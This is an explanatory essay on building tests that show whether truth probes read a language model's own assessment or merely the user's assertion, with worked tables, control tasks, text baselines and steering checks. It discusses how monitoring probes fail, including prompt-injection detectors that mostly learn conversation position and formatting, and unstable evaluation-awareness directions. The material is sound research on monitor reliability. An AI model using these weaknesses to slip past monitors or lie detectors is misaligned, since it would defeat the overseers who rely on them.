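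The programming tasks also show why a conflict is not necessarily a problem. The prompts included a notice that a function the models had just used was now deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models should therefore have followed the prompts, but they mostly kept using the old function. Fouilhé and colleagues give a similar example from football. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final may have learned that Argentina are the world champions. If a document reports that Spain beat them in that final, the model should answer "Spain". A monitor that treated learned knowledge as the truth would flag this correct answer.

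Models do not reliably make this distinction. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that documents easily override what a model learned about facts that never change, while facts that change regularly are harder to update. That is roughly the opposite of what a user would want. Augenstein also found that conflicts are much rarer in real retrieved documents than in the datasets researchers construct, which makes even a good detector less useful. Suppose one document in a hundred contradicts the model, and a probe flags 90% of those documents but also 5% of the documents that don't. Only about 15% of the documents it flags would contradict the model.

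The most useful comparison in the table is between the two cases with the false document and opposite instructions, because the instruction changes the answer the model is about to give but should not change the model's assessment. A probe is tracking the answer if its reading flips with the instruction. If the reading stays the same, the probe might be tracking the assessment, or it might be tracking only what the document states, since both prompts contain the same document.

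## How should a test be built so that the two can be told apart?

To find out whether a probe tracks the model's assessment or only a claim in its input, researchers have to vary the claim and the facts independently of each other.

A test could start from pairs of facts, such as the capitals of Australia and New Zealand. Swapping the capitals turns two true statements into two false ones, "Wellington is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", so every city and country appears equally often in true and false statements. Chen and colleagues similarly swapped the letters of two answers. Each statement appears in two prompts, one in which the user says it is true and one in which the user says it is false. Both prompts end by repeating the bare statement, and the researchers record the activations at its full stop, so the words just before that point are the same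 whatever the user said.

The test should use simple facts that the model gets right when no user has commented. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on single facts about cities did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Even a probe trained on such counting statements reached an AUROC of only 0.82. A weak truth signal on claims like these might mean only that the model had not worked out the answer.

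Ordinary data do not have this balance, because users are usually right. Suppose that a training set has 1,000 cases, half of the statements are true, and users are right 90% of the time:

| | User says it is true | User says it is false |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 450 | 50 |
| False statement | 50 | 450 |

A probe that responds only to the user's assertion gets 450 + 450 = 900 cases right, or 90%. It would also score about 90% on new cases from the same source, so the usual check on held-out data would not expose it. On a balanced set with 250 cases in each cell, it gets 250 + 250 = 500 right, or 50%. Scoring each cell separately shows why, because the probe scores 100% in the two cells where the user is right and 0% in the two where the user is wrong.

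Correct training labels don't prevent a probe from relying on what the input asserts. If a linear probe can recover the truth from the activations 85% of the time and the assertion nearly always, the assertion is the better predictor of the labels. A fitted probe will probably use both.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the problem with an agreement rate γ, the share of cases in which two candidate labels coincide. At γ = 1, no amount of fitting can show which label the probe has learned. The training set above has γ = 0.9, which leaves 100 cases to settle the question. The paper also works out γ for a design in which the same statement appears in both conditions. If a share *f* of the statements is false, then

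γ = ½[(1 − f) + f] = 0.5

whatever *f* is. The paper's two conditions are an honest and a deceptive instruction, but the same sum applies to affirming and denying.

### A probe that responds to both

Most real probes will probably fall between the extremes. The following mean scores are invented to show the arithmetic:

| | User says it is true | User says it is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
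| True statement | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False statement | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.40 | |

The effect of truth is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, and the effect of the assertion is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The probe's output depends on what is true, but it depends nearly as much on what the user says.

Unbalanced data would hide this. If users are right in a share *q* of the cases, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is

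gap = truth effect + (2q − 1) × assertion effect

With *q* at 0.9, the gap is 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.64, so attributing all of it to truth would overstate the truth effect by 60%. The same formula holds for activation vectors if truth and assertion each add a fixed vector. A difference-of-means direction fitted to the unbalanced data would then include 80% of the vector that separates affirmed statements from denied ones, while one fitted to data with *q* = 0.5 would include none of it.

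For a monitor, the most important comparison is between true statements that the user denies (0.60) and false statements that the user affirms (0.50). The difference, 0.10, always equals the truth effect minus the assertion effect. A probe with a truth effect well above zero can therefore still rank false statements that users affirm above true ones they deny, if its assertion effect is larger.

Researchers should report all four means, because different sets of means can give the same two effects. Means of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20, in the same order, also give effects of 0.40 and 0.30. But in this case the user's word raises the mean by only 0.10 for true statements and by 0.50 for false ones, which is much worse in a lie detector.

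A version without the claim also helps, because it shows whether affirming the claim raises the score or denying it lowers the score. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design. Each question appears with no source, with a source that endorses the right answer, and with the same source endorsing the wrong one. The two endorsements contain the same words with the answers swapped, so counting words cannot distinguish them.

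Users also express degrees of confidence. *Pander Score* (2026) measures deference as the slope of a model's expressed confidence against the confidence implied by the user's question. It fits a separate baseline for each proposition, so a model doesn't look deferential just because people tend to be confident about things that are true. The paper applies this to what models write, but the same regression would work on probe scores. In the invented table, the slope from full denial to full affirmation is 0.30.

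### Updating or deference

An assertion effect of 0.30 could still be reasonable updating. If the probe's scores are calibrated probabilities, we can calculate how reliable the user would have to be to justify it. A source that is right with probability *r* multiplies the odds of a statement by r/(1 − r) when it affirms the statement and divides them by the same number when it denies it, so the odds after affirmation are (r/(1 − r))² times the odds after denial. For the false statements in the table, the odds rise from 0.25 (a score of 0.20) to 1 (a score of 0.50). That is a factor of 4, so r/(1 − r) is 2 and *r* is about 0.67. For the true statements, the odds rise from 1.5 to 9, which gives an *r* of about 0.71. Both calculations treat the averages as if they were single cases. The invented scores would therefore be roughly appropriate for a user who is right about 70% of the time. Users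 in the balanced test are right only half of the time, but the model processes one prompt at a time and cannot infer that rate.

So the prompt should give the source's reliability as a number, and the researchers should vary that number. The table shows what to expect for a statement whose score starts at 0.50. Each entry is the score after the source affirms the statement minus the score after the source denies it.

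| Stated accuracy of the source | Updating by Bayes' theorem | Deference regardless of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | +0.30 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.30 |
| 90% | +0.80 | +0.30 |

The 20% row is the most demanding. When a source is usually wrong about yes-or-no questions, its "true" is evidence that the claim is false, so it should lower the score. Shapira and colleagues used the same three percentages, but their questions came from MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. A source that is right 20% of the time can still do better than guessing on such questions, so their experiment could not show this reversal.

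A test can also set a source's stated accuracy against its prestige. Yang and Yeung gave models a senior expert whose audited accuracy on such cases was 50% and an anonymous commenter whose accuracy was 90%. Before training, their Qwen model kept its answer against the expert only 44% of the time. After training on stated reliabilities, it did so 85% of the time, though it still followed the accurate commenter too rarely. The trained model made the right decision in 81% of cases when reliability was given as a percentage, but in 43% when it was given as a count, such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". A researcher who tested only counts might mistake a failure to use the number for deference.

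If the probe's score shifts by the same amount however reliable the source is, there are two possible explanations. The model's assessment may change whenever somebody asserts something, or the probe may be picking up a record of the assertion that has no influence on the assessment. The second is more likely if the coin-flip source's assertions move the probe's score but don't affect the model's answers to related questions.

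### Memorised labels

Probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using ELMo, an early language model, and probes that identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

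| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorized nearly all of it. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer merely made words easier to identify.

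For a truth probe, the control would randomly label each fact "true" or "false" and keep that label across every wording and user message. A probe that predicts these labels well on new wordings of the same facts can memorise facts. If the probe is trained and tested on different facts, the random labels should be unlearnable, so accuracy should fall to about 50%.

Source names need the same care if the test varies how reliable the sources are. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) trained probes to tell credible news brands from less credible ones inside a model that reads images and text. The probes were perfectly accurate at every layer, which the paper attributes to a shortcut through the brands' names. Probes trained on random labels for the brands still averaged 0.64.

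Later researchers have disputed what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the control may be an easier and rather unnatural task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the model's weights were random. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not leave a pure measure of what the model encodes.

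Control tasks detect memorisation, but a probe that responds only to the user's assertion would pass one easily, because the assertion is a real feature of the activations and random labels don't match it. Detecting such a probe requires the crossed design.

### What the text alone gives away

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its length, its keywords and any year it mentions. The paper tests whether a model will answer correctly. If such a test mixes easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training, a classifier can predict most of the errors from whether the question mentions 2025. The paper therefore adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, which serve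 the same purpose as the users who are wrong in the crossed design.

Truth datasets do fairly well by this standard. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of the statements Marks and Tegmark used, and on most of the datasets they did little better than chance. But wording can matter a great deal when a probe is tested on a new dataset. A classifier trained on the wording of "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the wording it associated with true statements now appeared in false ones, and vice versa. Truth probes tested on the same transfer have published accuracies of 0.07 and 0.55.

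In the crossed test, a classifier that only counts words cannot beat 50% at telling true statements from false ones, because each city and country appears in as many true statements as false ones. But it can tell perfectly whether the user affirmed or denied a statement, because the user's message contains the word "true" or "false". A probe that separates affirmed from denied statements is therefore no evidence that the model attributes a belief to anyone. Simple word counts similarly explained much of Duszenko's probe results.

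In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (October 2026) examined probes that raise an alarm when an AI agent has just read a prompt injection. Researchers usually train these probes on attacked conversations, taking the harmless examples from before or after the attack. As a text baseline, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about text lengths. Without access to the model or the words, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

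They then compared each attack with a "clean twin" and a look-alike. The clean twin was the same moment of the same task without the injected text, and the look-alike put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table gives the median share of cases that probes flagged across six models, in applications the probes had seen in training.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | AUROC, attack against twin |
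|---|---|---|---|
| Usual probe and data | 80% | 98% | 0.87 |
| New classifier, usual data | 59% | 95% | 0.92 |
| New classifier, twins and look-alikes added | 17% | 11% | 0.98 |

The probes had detected something about the injection from the start, since 0.87 is well above chance, but they had mixed it with the position and the formatting. Adding matched harmless data helped more than just adding harmless data. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding as many harmless moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. In unfamiliar applications, false alarms stayed low, but the new probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the usual probe.

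Kale and Vishwanath did not test truth probes, and an injection is not the same as a false claim, so their result bears on truth probes by analogy. Conversations in which users assert falsehoods may also differ from other conversations in length, tone and topic, and a probe could learn any of these differences. In the crossed test, the same statement with the user's verdict reversed serves as the clean twin.

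### The wording of the prompt

Each condition so far has had only one wording, and a different wording might give a different result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model registers that a prompt is a test. Researchers commonly compute a difference-of-means direction between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that look like ordinary use, then score how well it separates new cases. Two earlier studies compared these scores across models, and one found that they rose with model size while the other found the opposite.

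Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six to suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. With one pair, the correlation between score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models was +0.94. Changing only the ordinary-use wording made it −0.82. Scores rose with size for 21 pairs and fell for 15, so the choice of prompt alone could reproduce either published trend. Four models are few for a correlation, but two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

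The directions also differed between pairs of wordings. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, compared with 0.9995 for two directions from the same pair computed on separate halves of the items.

More test items would not have helped. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison between models with

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/kn)

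where *k* is the number of wordings and *n* the number of blocks of items. σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw measures how far different wordings rank the models differently, σ²_mi does the same for items, and σ²_res is the rest. With unlimited items and one wording, reliability reached only 0.021, on a scale where 0.80 is the conventional target. With unlimited wordings and the original items, it reached 0.541. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough.

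Noël also scrambled the labels that define one published direction by swapping the two sides of randomly chosen prompt pairs. The resulting directions should carry no information about evaluation, yet they scored 70% to 116% as high as the published values. This is partly because the score is taken from the best layer and counts a separation as a success whichever class scores higher, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to do well. It is also partly because the test set's two classes were easy to separate, since a word-counting classifier could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A shuffled-label control therefore has to repeat every step of the real analysis, including the choice of layer, and the real score should be compared with the control's score rather than with 0.5, which is too low a baseline.

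Noël did not test truth probes either, though researchers build many truth directions by the same subtraction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how far the truth direction turns when the prompt first asks "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the direction found with the question was almost at right angles to the one from bare statements. Directions from differently worded questions, however, were closely aligned with one another. The large change may therefore come more from asking the model to judge at all than from how the request is worded.

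In the crossed test, researchers should write several ways for the user to affirm and to deny a claim, combine them, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. They should report the truth effect and the assertion effect for each wording, since an average could hide a wording under which the probe tracks what the user says.

Researchers also have to decide whether to refit the probe after the user replies. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to a model's first answer, froze it and tracked its score after a scripted user reply. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved with the answer the model kept. Freezing the probe makes scores from before and after the reply comparable. But if the reply rotates the direction that the probe reads, as the passages did in the work of Adarsh and colleagues, a frozen probe will misread the model's assessment even when that assessment hasn't changed. A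 second probe, fitted to balanced data from after the reply, would show whether the information was still there.

### Changing the activations

The balanced data also provide two difference-of-means vectors for steering, one for truth and one for the assertion. Adding each separately would test Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, since only the assertion vector should change the model's report of what the user said. If that vector also changes answers to related questions, the source's stated reliability again helps show whether the change is reasonable.

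Interventions need shuffled controls, because any large enough intervention can disturb a model. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and added a direction fitted to correct and incorrect answers. Adding one unit of this direction raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by 2.39 logits. Directions fitted to shuffled labels changed the relative score by 0.002 logits, and random directions changed it by 0.0001.

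### Separating the assessment from the answer

A direction that changes how likely a model is to reply "Yes" could represent the word rather than the model's assessment. Jang and colleagues address this by changing the instruction while the model judges the same material, so that the same assessment requires a different reply. They might ask "Is the proposed answer correct?", ask "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", or tell the model to write "No" if the answer is correct.

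They start with a difference-of-means readout *w*, which separates correct from incorrect answers just before the model replies to the ordinary question. For each input *i* they also compute the difference between its activations under two instructions *a* and *b*:

h_i(a) − h_i(b)

Since the input is the same, the difference can only come from the instruction. They subtract the average difference and look for the directions along which the remaining differences vary most. These directions, typically about eight, form the columns of a matrix *E* and span what Jang and colleagues call the expression subspace. The isolated judgment is the readout without its part in that subspace:

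w_isolated = (I − EEᵀ)w

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

In a made-up example, each activation vector has two numbers. The first is +1 if the model assesses the answer as correct and −1 if not. The second is +1 if the model is about to say "Yes" and −1 if it is about to say "No".

| | Ordinary question | Negated question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed as correct | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
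| Assessed as incorrect | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |

The readout is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). It scores the two cases 4 and −4 under the ordinary question but scores both 0 under the negated one, so it no longer separates them. The paired differences all lie along (0, 1), so the formula removes the second number from the readout and leaves (2, 0). This new readout scores the cases 2 and −2 under both questions.

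The real results followed this pattern. Besides correctness, the models judged whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a reply is safe. The table gives the AUROC against the correct labels.

| Task | Readout, ordinary question | Readout, negated question | Isolated judgment, negated question | Model's own verdict, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.665 |
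| Entailment | 0.866 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.627 |
| Safety | 0.903 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.782 |

Each task's subspace was found using negated questions from other tasks, not the task's own. This required no labels, but fitting *w* did. The recovery also held for a new family of instructions with unseen wordings, where the isolated judgment scored 0.792 on the negated correctness question and removing a random subspace of the same size did not help.

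Jang and colleagues also fitted the readout to the models' own ordinary verdicts instead of the correct labels. On inputs where a model contradicted itself, for instance by answering "Yes" to both "correct?" and "incorrect?", the isolated judgment from the negated run still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. The models had apparently kept the same assessment but failed to turn it into the right word.

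A readout fitted halfway through the network scored about the same under the ordinary question (0.786) as under the negated one (0.783). A readout fitted nine tenths of the way through scored 0.813 under the ordinary question and 0.632 under the negated one. A researcher who wants the assessment rather than the verdict may therefore do better to read from the middle layers.

The method may still partly measure something other than the model's assessment of truth, such as how likely the answer sounds. A readout taken at the end of the proposed answer, before the model had seen any question about it, already reached 0.741. A readout taken after the question reached 0.812, which suggests that the model adds an evaluation when asked for one.

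The method separates the assessment only from the verdict, because Jang and colleagues varied the instruction and not a stated claim. If the toy vectors had a third number, +1 when the user had affirmed the answer and −1 when the user had denied it, that number would be the same under both instructions. The paired differences would therefore be zero in that position, and the subspace would not include it. If the readout had learned to depend on the user's opinion, the isolated judgment would depend on it too.

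If the method were extended to pairs of prompts in which the user affirms a statement in one and denies it in the other, the formula could remove part of the model's assessment along with the record of the claim. This would happen if the model treats the user's word as evidence, because its assessment would then also differ between the two prompts. Pairs in which the source is right exactly half of the time would be safer, because such a source should leave the assessment unchanged. They would work only if the model ignores such sources, which the reliability test can check beforehand.
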